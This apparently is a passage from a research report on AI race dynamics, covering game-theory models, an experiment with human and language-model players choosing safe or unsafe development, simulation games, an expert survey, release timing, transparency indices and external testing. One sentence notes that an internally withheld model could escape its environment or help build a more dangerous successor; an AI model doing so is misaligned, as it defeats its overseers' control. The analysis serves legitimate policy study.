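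Inspection can have the same effect if the penalty is large enough. Suppose that in Han and colleagues' short race an inspector could disqualify an unsafe developer before it collected the prize, which would then go entirely to its rival. At *s* = 1.5 and a 60% risk of disaster, unsafe conduct would normally spread, but with disqualification safe conduct would spread even if the inspector caught unsafe developers only 24% of the time. At a 40% risk of disaster, it would have to catch them 41% of the time. An inspector that misses most violations can therefore still change behaviour, provided that the developers it catches lose the prize and not just a few weeks' sales.

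Customers mostly reward the kinds of safety that affect them, such as reliability and data protection. They have no reason to pay more for a lab that contributes less to the shared hazard in Gan's model, because they face the same danger whichever lab they buy from. Labs would compete to reduce that hazard only if someone else made it affect their chances of winning. A government could do this by admitting models to the market only after they had passed a test for catastrophic risks. Labs would then race to pass the test, and the public would be safer only to the extent that the test measured the real danger.

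## Experiments, simulation games and an expert survey

Experiments can test whether people in a race behave as the models above predict. Simulation games add secrets, theft and broken promises, but they make it much harder to tell what caused an outcome.

### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom finished. Each participant acted for a company racing against one other company. In every round, the two players simultaneously chose between safe development, which added 1 step of progress, and unsafe development, which added 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it took nine rounds on average and players didn't know which round would be the last.

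The player with more progress at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe choices also earned more in each round. An unsafe choice earned 2.4 points and a safe one 1 if the rival chose safely, or 2 and 0.6 if the rival chose unsafely.

At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the fraction of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. If players tied, both faced this risk, but a loser never did.

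The table shows what players could expect from a race of five rounds with a maximum risk of 60%.

| Choices | Final progress (A, B) | A's expected points | B's expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 5, 5 | 55 | 55 |
| B unsafe in round 1, otherwise both safe | 5, 5.5 | 4.6 | 93.6 |
| B unsafe in round 1, A unsafe in round 2, otherwise both safe | 5.5, 5.5 | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| Both always unsafe | 7.5, 7.5 | 24 | 24 |

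In the second row, B has made one unsafe choice in five, so its risk of a setback is a fifth of 60%, or 12%. It has an 88% chance of keeping its 106.4 points, so its expected score is 93.6 points. A can gain almost 45 points by responding with one unsafe choice of its own. B therefore benefits from making the first unsafe choice only if A does not respond, and A can respond because it sees what B has done.

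In this race, a lead of half a step wins the whole prize. In the terms of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the race has unlimited decisiveness, which is when close rivals have the most reason to cut corners.

### What the players responded to

After the first round, participants chose the unsafe option 58% of the time on average. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting data, that people would choose the safe option more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the rate of unsafe choices was 56% in both groups. They had also expected people's appetite for risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, to predict their choices in the race, but it did not.

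The researchers then added the group with a maximum risk of 10%, whose members chose the unsafe option 64% of the time. Some of the difference may come from who took part. About 69% of this group were South African, compared with 23% of the group with a maximum risk of 60%, and the difference in unsafe choices was not statistically significant after adjusting for nationality and other characteristics.

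The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move. If the rival had just chosen unsafe, the odds that the player would do the same were about 2.3 times as high. For someone who would otherwise choose unsafe half the time, the chance would rise to about 70%. This estimate is uncertain. Among players who had just chosen safe themselves, the ratio was about 1.8 in the main analysis but 1.3, just short of statistical significance, in a second analysis that allowed each pair its own general level of risk-taking. Even so, the software paired people at random, so if some pairs took more risks than others, the players had probably influenced each other.

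The evidence that a player's position affects their choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han report that players who were behind tended to choose unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but they give regression estimates rather than percentages for each position. When both players had just been safe, being one step further ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. This result was only just statistically significant, and was not significant when first-round choices were excluded. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to do so again.

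Unsafe choices put players ahead, so people who like taking risks tend to be in the lead. This can hide any calming effect of leading. The payoffs also give trailing players a reason other than fear to take risks. A player who is certain to lose cannot suffer a setback and earns 1.4 points more per round by choosing unsafe, whatever the rival does.

Every treatment showed players their rival's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and progress, so the experiment cannot show how hiding this information would affect behaviour. To test that, some pairs would have to race without seeing each other's progress. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest transparency and monitoring as ways to interrupt unsafe behaviour, but their players already had this information and still chose unsafe moves more often than not.

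### How this compares with the formal models

The evolutionary model behind the experiment predicts a sudden shift from unsafe to safe play as the maximum risk rises. With its standard settings, nearly everyone is unsafe when the maximum risk is 10% or 60%, and nearly everyone is safe at 90%. At 90%, the strategy that spreads is to start safe and then copy the opponent. A player who does this against an unsafe opponent stays half a step behind for the rest of the race, which is an advantage because only winners can suffer a setback.

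People's behaviour changed far less with risk than the model predicted. To match it, Fernández Domingos and Han had to give payoffs much less influence over which strategies spread and let players experiment at random more often. The model then fits the overall rates reasonably well, but largely by treating people's choices as noisy. If company executives are equally unresponsive to changes in risk, penalties set just above a calculated threshold may achieve little.

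The experiment better supports the idea that restraint depends on a rival's visible conduct. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms stop or slow down because they expect others to notice and follow. Many participants in the experiment similarly copied their rival's moves, whether safe or unsafe. A developer that could show rivals it was still taking precautions might therefore encourage them to do the same, and one caught cutting corners might set off a wider decline in precautions. The rival's conduct also predicted participants' choices more reliably than its position did, which suggests that evidence about precautions could have quite different effects from evidence about capability.

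The results provide little evidence on whether close rivals cut corners. If they do, risk-taking should be highest when players are level and lower when either is far ahead. The analysis assumed a linear effect of position, so it could not detect a peak in the middle. The game's payoffs also rule out part of the predicted mechanism. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a state that is far behind gives up on risky attempts to win, but in this game a player with no hope of winning still has every reason to be unsafe.

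The larger difference between the experiment and AI development is that a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so players never had to weigh winning against harm to their rival or the public.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven AI language models. Each model played 30 two-player races against a copy of itself, ten at each level of risk. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ranged from 73% to 83%. The human average was 56%.

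The next table compares rates at each maximum risk for the five models with published breakdowns. The human figures leave out the first round.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model's prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
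| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to the human rates, but its choices follow a different pattern. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each population's next choice and measured how much the predictions relied on each piece of information. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most similar to people in this respect, at 51%, although it was unsafe less than half as often.

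People also differed from one another much more than copies of the same model did. The researchers sorted play in the first five rounds into eleven common patterns. Human players appeared in all eleven, while the Claude Opus 5 players all fell into two of them.

Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every decision at a maximum risk of 10% and in almost none at 90%. Its overall rate of unsafe decisions was 33%, so it was probably safe nearly every time at 60% too. This is close to what would be best for both players together, since two players who are always safe earn more than two who are always unsafe once the maximum risk passes about 13%. The model may have played this way because its opponent was a copy of itself and was equally cautious. It might behave differently against a person or another company's model.

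Pham and colleagues were cautious about calling the models' choices strategic. They tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its understanding of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. This model was not one of the seven, so the test doesn't show that those models made the same mistakes. Their choices did, however, depend heavily on instructions. In the models tested for this, describing the company's executive as very willing rather than very unwilling to take risks raised the unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points.

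The researchers ran races with three, four and five players for only two models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%, so neither became steadily less safe as the number of players grew. These results only weakly test Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' prediction that more firms mean less safety, because the payoffs also changed. For example, five safe players each lose 0.2 points per round, whereas two safe players each gain 1 point.

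In these larger races, GPT-5-nano's unsafe rate was 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. When its instructions favoured risk, the rate was higher for leaders (63%) than for those in last place (50%). Pham and colleagues think this reversal probably reflects which players get into the lead, a problem that also complicates the human results.

Five of the seven models were small and inexpensive, so their developers' strongest systems may play differently. Results ranged from 17% to 83% across the models, so a researcher who used language models in place of human participants could get very different answers depending on the model.

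### Games with secrets and stolen models

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, lets players hide a great deal, whereas players in the experiment could hide nothing. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players.

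Four teams usually represent the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn covers two years. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, including ones it invents, and divides its research effort among technologies. Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have chosen, and they can keep actions and research secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often with dice. A team that builds the most advanced kind of AI in the game must roll dice to find out whether that AI is safe.

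Secret research rarely stayed secure in the games, where the theft of models or research methods was among the most common events. The success of a secret project often depended on whether its owner could keep hackers out. Late in a game, one side frequently led in AI while the other led in hacking. A successful theft could then let the other side catch up immediately, often after the leader had spent the whole game building an advantage. The formal models treat what rivals know as fixed or as something a developer reveals after a delay, but theft gives a rival the information and the capability together, and can happen when there is no time left to negotiate.

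Teams also struggled to judge one another's intentions. Companies emphasised safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority in their own research. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think laggards felt justified because, without an agreement protecting their independence, a rival's AI looked like a threat to their survival. The facilitators' account does not show whether each laggard was right about the threat or had misread a leader that meant it no harm. None of the formal models discussed above allows a laggard to attack, so they may understate the danger of revealing a large lead.

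The facilitators found that a build-up of military power was less destabilising than a build-up of hacking power. They suggested that this could be because teams built military power openly but much of their hacking power in secret. Yet when all research was public, the companies still almost always raced. The facilitators report that races generally developed anyway, so this does not show that publication made them worse. It does count against the idea that publication alone removes the contest, as happens in Gan's model.

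In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop advanced AI jointly, at least one of them usually cheated. The facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the teams had put more effort into verification. The best outcomes tended to come when players recognized the danger early, spent years building trust and made agreements with strict checks. But players rarely prioritized audits of AI companies.

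Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the final turn. Each team then rolled separately, and a single unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending. If three teams each had an 80% chance of success, all three would succeed only 51% of the time. This resembles Emery-Xu and colleagues' case in which a loser can also cause a disaster. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the deploying team the option to wait. No team delayed because of immediate safety concerns, even though many players knew the subject well.

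These observations don't support probability estimates, such as the chance that a real agreement would fail. The facilitators designed the game, judged the outcomes and later interpreted what had happened. They filed written reports on only 17 of the 43 games and otherwise relied mainly on memory. Many players came from groups already concerned about AI risk, and most players, including those who played Chinese leaders, were American or European.

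The rules also produced some of the results. The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, and they set up the game so that companies would outpace governments that did not act early. Sessions also have to end within a few hours, and a team near the end has little to lose by breaking a promise. The games are more useful for finding possibilities missing from a model, such as a theft in the last turn, than for estimating how likely those possibilities are.

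### What experts expect from competition

In a survey, researchers can at least ask for probabilities directly. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

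One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that companies or states race to develop and deploy AI, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts rated how severe this risk would be over five years if organisations carried on as they were. Its expected severity was 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), the highest score to two decimal places, tied with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, but the much lower threshold of a financial loss above $100 billion also counted.

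The 95% confidence interval for that average is 12.0% to 21.6%. This range reflects uncertainty about the panel's mean, and individual opinions varied much more widely. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the extreme outcomes, with some assigning catastrophe a far higher probability than others. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the most worried may be overrepresented. The researchers also note that specialists in a risk often give higher probabilities of disaster than forecasters with good track records do.

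The experts then gave new estimates, assuming that governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by more than half, to about 7%, whereas the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. The panel may have considered racing relatively easy to discourage. But the survey deliberately left these efforts undefined, so one expert could have had an international treaty in mind and another a set of voluntary standards.

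Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts which remedies would work, so the fall from 16.6% to 7% can't be attributed to sharing information. The experts also did not say whether they would want developers to reveal their capabilities, their safety evidence or both. In their discussion, Saeri and colleagues list transparency requirements and monitoring alongside regulation, liability and compulsory insurance as ways to make companies bear costs that now fall on the public.

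## The record on release timing and published information

Since 2024, AI developers have released models more often and, by one widely used measure, told the public less about them. This is consistent with competition making companies hurry and keep secrets, but the record shows only an association. Over the same period, the industry attracted far more money, fought copyright lawsuits and prepared for new laws, and any of these could have changed what companies release and publish.

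### How often developers release models

*The Release Clock*, a newsletter article by Segreto, counts flagship releases by seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot. There were 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. The average gap between consecutive releases by any of the seven fell from 29 days to 14 and then to 8.

No single company releases models that often. Seven developers released 23 models in half a year, an average of one per developer every 55 days, compared with about 106 days in 2025 and seven months in 2024. The trend also depends on what counts as a flagship. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically compiled tally of all language models from ten developers, lists 84 releases in 2025 and 55 in the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, the 2026 total would be only about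 12% higher than the 2025 total, whereas Segreto's count is on course to nearly double. Some of the recent acceleration may come from more releases qualifying as flagships.

Individual companies' release dates avoid some of these problems. The intervals below use dates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, except for the GPT-5.6 date, which comes from *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026). They leave out smaller and intermediate models.

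| Developer | Models | Days between successive releases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2024 to August 2025 | GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1, o3, GPT-5 | 122, 96, 120, 113 |
| OpenAI, August 2025 to July 2026 | GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 | 98, 28, 56, 28, 49, 77 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 to May 2026 | Claude Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 75, 111, 73, 70, 42 |
| Google, March 2025 to February 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro | 232, 93 |

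OpenAI's average interval between releases fell from 113 days to 56. It then released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about two months after GPT-5.6. Some other developers did not speed up. Meta took about a year to follow Llama 4 with its next flagship, Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026. *Plotting AI model release cadence* found that DeepSeek kept to roughly one release a quarter.

The pace of releases is a poor guide to how fast AI capability is advancing, because the gains from one release to the next shrank as the intervals shortened. GPT-5.1 scored no higher than GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, the best score on that index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, while the seven companies in Segreto's count came to release flagships about four times as often.

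The dates do give some evidence about decisiveness, the value of a small lead. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year after March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. If the leader really changes that often, a small lead is worth little.

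But these figures are for models, and a company often overtakes its own model. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 took the top spot one after another between December 2025 and April 2026. The margins can also be tiny. GPT-5.2 scored 153.8, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which it displaced, scored 153.4. Both estimates are uncertain by several points. The record is some evidence that leads in the ordinary product market are fragile. It provides little evidence about a race to automate AI research, where unreleased models would matter most.

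### Releases timed against a rival

Rival developers often release models close together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that four developers released major models within 25 days in November and December 2025. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other.

Chance explains some of this clustering. If the 23 flagships in the first half of 2026 had come out on random days, one or two pairs would probably have shared a date. Two releases within minutes of each other are harder to attribute to chance, although companies favour the same weekdays and hours, which makes such coincidences more likely.

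Companies' statements about their release dates are better evidence. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but it had already planned to release the model around then, so it is unclear whether R1 affected the date.

The second case is GPT-5.2. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and Altman soon declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. The Verge reported that OpenAI then moved GPT-5.2's release up from later in December. The model came out on 11 December, 28 days after GPT-5.1. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing.

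These cases suggest that a rival can lead a company to move a release by days or weeks. They don't show what work, if any, OpenAI gave up to meet an earlier date. Skipping the final polishing of a finished model is less risky than cutting safety tests short, and it's impossible to tell from the release date alone which of these a company did.

### What developers publish

The most detailed measure of disclosure is an index that academics have compiled since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items, each worth one point. Thirty-four items concern what went into a flagship model, such as training data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including tests of its risks; and 36 concern its use. Two researchers scored each item separately, and the companies could then contest the results.

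The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Changes in the method could account for much of the fall. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same, and the researchers made several others stricter. Seven companies reported on themselves, down from 14, and the researchers had to search for public information about the other six. In 2023, when the researchers relied on public information for every company, the average was 37.

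Some of the decline is harder to discount. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-last in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but later stopped doing so.

A second index, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), judges safety practices more broadly. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for now. The table gives results for the eight companies that appear in both indexes.

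| Company | Transparency score, 2025 (out of 100) | Change from 2024 | Overall safety grade, 2026 | Grade for information sharing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | C+ | B+ |
| Google | 41 | −6 | C | B− |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | C | B− |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Not scored in 2024 | F | D− |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | Not scored in 2024 | D− | D |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | F | D− |
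| xAI | 14 | Not scored in 2024 | F | D |

Since the previous edition in winter 2025, OpenAI's overall grade had fallen from C+ to C, and xAI's and DeepSeek's from D to F, while Meta's had risen from D to D+. A poor grade can mean that a company does poor safety work or only that it discloses little about that work, because the experts relied mainly on public information and four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey.

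Companies are most secretive about what goes into their models. On average, they earned 15% of the points for disclosing the properties of their training data and 26% for disclosing computing power. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much computing power their final training runs used. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported scores, so outsiders can't tell how much of a high score came from a model having already seen the answers.

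AI companies publish less information about risk than about performance. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability scores attract customers, while evidence of risk could invite lawsuits.

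Delays in publishing safety documents are harder to measure. Google's late safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro led British lawmakers to ask whether the company had kept its public commitments. Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 with a technical report still to come. None of these sources records the delay for every release, so they are not enough to check whether delays grow as releases become more frequent.

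### Whether competition makes developers secretive

Companies have sometimes given competition as a reason for secrecy. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, data and training method, citing both competition and safety. In 2024 OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its o1 model from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun waiting six months before publishing research papers it considered strategic.

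The leading companies are open about some things, which one would not expect if competition simply reduced disclosure. The next table shows the share of available points that seven companies earned in four parts of Wan and colleagues' index. "Model information" includes a model's size and architecture.

| Company | Model information | Computing power | Risks | Safeguards in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
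| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Google | 0% | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| DeepSeek | 75% | 44% | 20% | 20% |
| Meta | 75% | 22% | 20% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 75% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a fair amount about risks and safeguards but almost nothing about how they had built their models. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba did roughly the reverse. Leading companies guard their methods because rivals would benefit from copying them. A follower can attract users by letting them download its model, which reveals the architecture anyway. It may also have done less safety testing, which would leave it less to report. xAI disclosed little of either kind, so it does not fit this pattern.

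The three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers may demand documentation, so competition for them may increase disclosure. But these companies are also not competing to build the most capable model, so they may have less to protect. Wan and colleagues think each company's own choice matters most, because companies under similar pressures scored very differently.

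The companies that release fastest are not the ones that disclose least. Anthropic and OpenAI have sped up their releases and still score better on risk than Meta, which released far less often and lost 29 points in a year. This comparison covers only a few companies and cannot show what each would have published under less time pressure.

### What rivals gain from releases and publications

Releasing a model, unlike publishing a report about it, lets rivals collect its responses to a great many questions and train their own models to imitate them, a technique called distillation.

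When DeepSeek released R1, it measured how much distillation can help. It trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced largely with R1. One of them, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 72.6% on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. The same starting model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error. DeepSeek could see all of R1's reasoning, but a rival copying a closed model usually can't see that model's reasoning. Because rivals could train on it, closed developers have a commercial reason to hide reasoning, even if outsiders could use it to check for unsafe behaviour.

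Keeping a model closed may not stop some rivals from copying it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's figures indicate the scale of the alleged copying but not how much it improved the rivals' models.

Distillation requires access to a model, so a developer that fears being copied this way has a reason to delay a release or limit who can use the model. The developer has hardly any reason to withhold the safety test results in the system card, because distillation doesn't require them.

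Copying and independent research together keep followers fairly close. Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The estimate depends somewhat on how one measures the lag, since the average gap in score was 8 points, which would take nearly seven months to close at 14 points a year. In hacking and other cyber skills, the lag is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

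These figures don't isolate the effect of publication. A follower may learn from papers, copy outputs, hire a rival's staff or make the same discovery itself. The best-known recent case suggests that a follower may not need the leader to publish its method. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, about four months later. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* observes that open models were much closer behind at the start of this period than they had been after GPT-4.

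The release of o1 showed that such a model was possible, which may have helped DeepSeek decide which line of research to fund. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, though, and nobody can know how long R1 would have taken if o1 had stayed secret. Still, the case suggests that hiding a training method may protect a lead for only a few months once the product is public.

DeepSeek published its method and weights, which made it harder for any other developer to delay the spread of reasoning models by withholding its own. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) makes this point and adds that the effect differs between users. A well-equipped national laboratory can use free weights that a small hospital lacks the hardware or staff to run. In 2019, OpenAI took 264 days from announcement to publish the largest version of GPT-2, whereas Moonshot took 11 days for Kimi K3.

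Companies may already have a rough idea of their rivals' progress from staff who change jobs and investors who ask questions. If so, publishing general statements about capability, such as the figures OpenAI released in November 2026, informs the public more than it informs competitors. Competitors would learn more if their existing estimates were badly wrong.

### Models that stay inside the company

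In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and gave it to selected partners before any public release. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this choice. An attacker can turn a vulnerability into a working attack sooner than a defender can distribute a patch, so giving both the model at once helps the attacker. Giving it only to defenders leaves attackers one generation behind while defenders distribute patches.

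There are signs that the head start was useful. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Other models had also improved by then, so Mythos may not account for the whole increase. Anthropic slowed the release but did not hide the capability, so rivals and the public knew roughly what the model could do before they could use it.

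In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and, five days later, said that a more powerful unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, Axios reported. The public could test Astra but had to rely on OpenAI for information about the stronger model.

This gap could widen. In the November report on employees' fears about unreleased models, Mills wrote that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said the company might slow down or hold back.

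Anthropic's objection is sound. Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it, but the model can still escape its intended environment or help to build a more dangerous successor. Withholding models also lengthens Fudenberg and Koh's deployment lag, which increases the temptation to race in secret. It would also make the release dates above harder to interpret, because a long interval could mean either that a company had slowed its research or that it had stopped showing the results.

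Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that companies should disclose dangerous capabilities closer to when they notice them. That would separate disclosure from release, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Early disclosure works less well when the announcement itself helps an attacker.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published an internal Claude model's results on lattice cryptography, including a new attack. Lattice cryptography is a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break the main American standards. Anthropic and OpenAI instead restricted access to the details of other weaknesses and told the US government about them, according to the companies' joint statement of 5 December. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography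 research, but they did not announce a pause in the statement.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. The short lags between leading and following developers support her argument. If others can find the same weaknesses within months, secrecy provides time to replace vulnerable systems but doesn't protect them for long. That time is useful only if the people responsible for the systems know enough to start, and attackers have already learned that there is something to find.

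### The "race to the top" and its record

Anthropic has long argued that a careful company at the frontier can start a "race to the top". If a successful developer adopts a safety practice and shows that it is affordable, its rivals' employees and customers can ask why those rivals don't do the same. Lawmakers can also require the practice without guessing whether it is feasible. In the two-firm game at the start, this would lower the payoff for being the only hasty firm, perhaps enough to make trust between the firms matter.

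The spread of safety frameworks is the best evidence for this. In a framework, a company describes the capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model approaches them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Also that May, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul each promised to write one. Meta and xAI published theirs later.

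That order is consistent with copying, but governments were asking for such documents at the same time. The Future of Life Institute also notes that five American developers published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. The practice has spread less widely elsewhere. In July 2026, the institute was still urging DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai to publish full frameworks.

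The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their most expensive promise, which was to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a voluntary system eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

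OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a clause of this kind, which lets the company adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so and judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully. There is a reasonable case for such a clause, because a company that stops alone may lose its influence while most of the danger continues, as it did in Gan's model of three labs.

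But the clause can spread low standards in the same way the race to the top is supposed to spread high ones. If every company may relax its safeguards when a rival does, the least careful company can set the standard for all of them. OpenAI's two conditions limit this risk, although OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the second.

Several leading AI companies have moved towards promising to stop development if others do. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind endorsed the option of a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each made it conditional on developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together under verifiable terms. None offered to stop first or specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

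Companies have therefore copied one another's frameworks more readily than they have kept promises that could make them fall behind competitors. That would make sense if companies followed a good example only while doing so required little sacrifice. The early frameworks may also have made later laws easier to write, in which case they did more good than the broken pledges suggest. The dates cannot settle this, because nobody knows what rivals and governments would have done if Anthropic had never published a framework.

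## The record on testing by outsiders

Outsiders need access to a company's models, records and staff to tell whether it follows its own safety framework, and the company controls that access. In 2024, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* pointed out that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but seemed to have had no special access since. By November 2026, METR staff were working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors.

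### Who tests, and on whose terms

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine outside testers for a single developer, apparently OpenAI. Two are government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). METR and Apollo Research look for dangerous autonomy and deception, while firms such as SecureBio specialise in one kind of misuse. The list also includes testers from Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Researchers without an agreement can test a model only after its release, as any customer could. Rival developers can also test released models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 when they ran their safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. OpenAI called this the first exercise of its kind.

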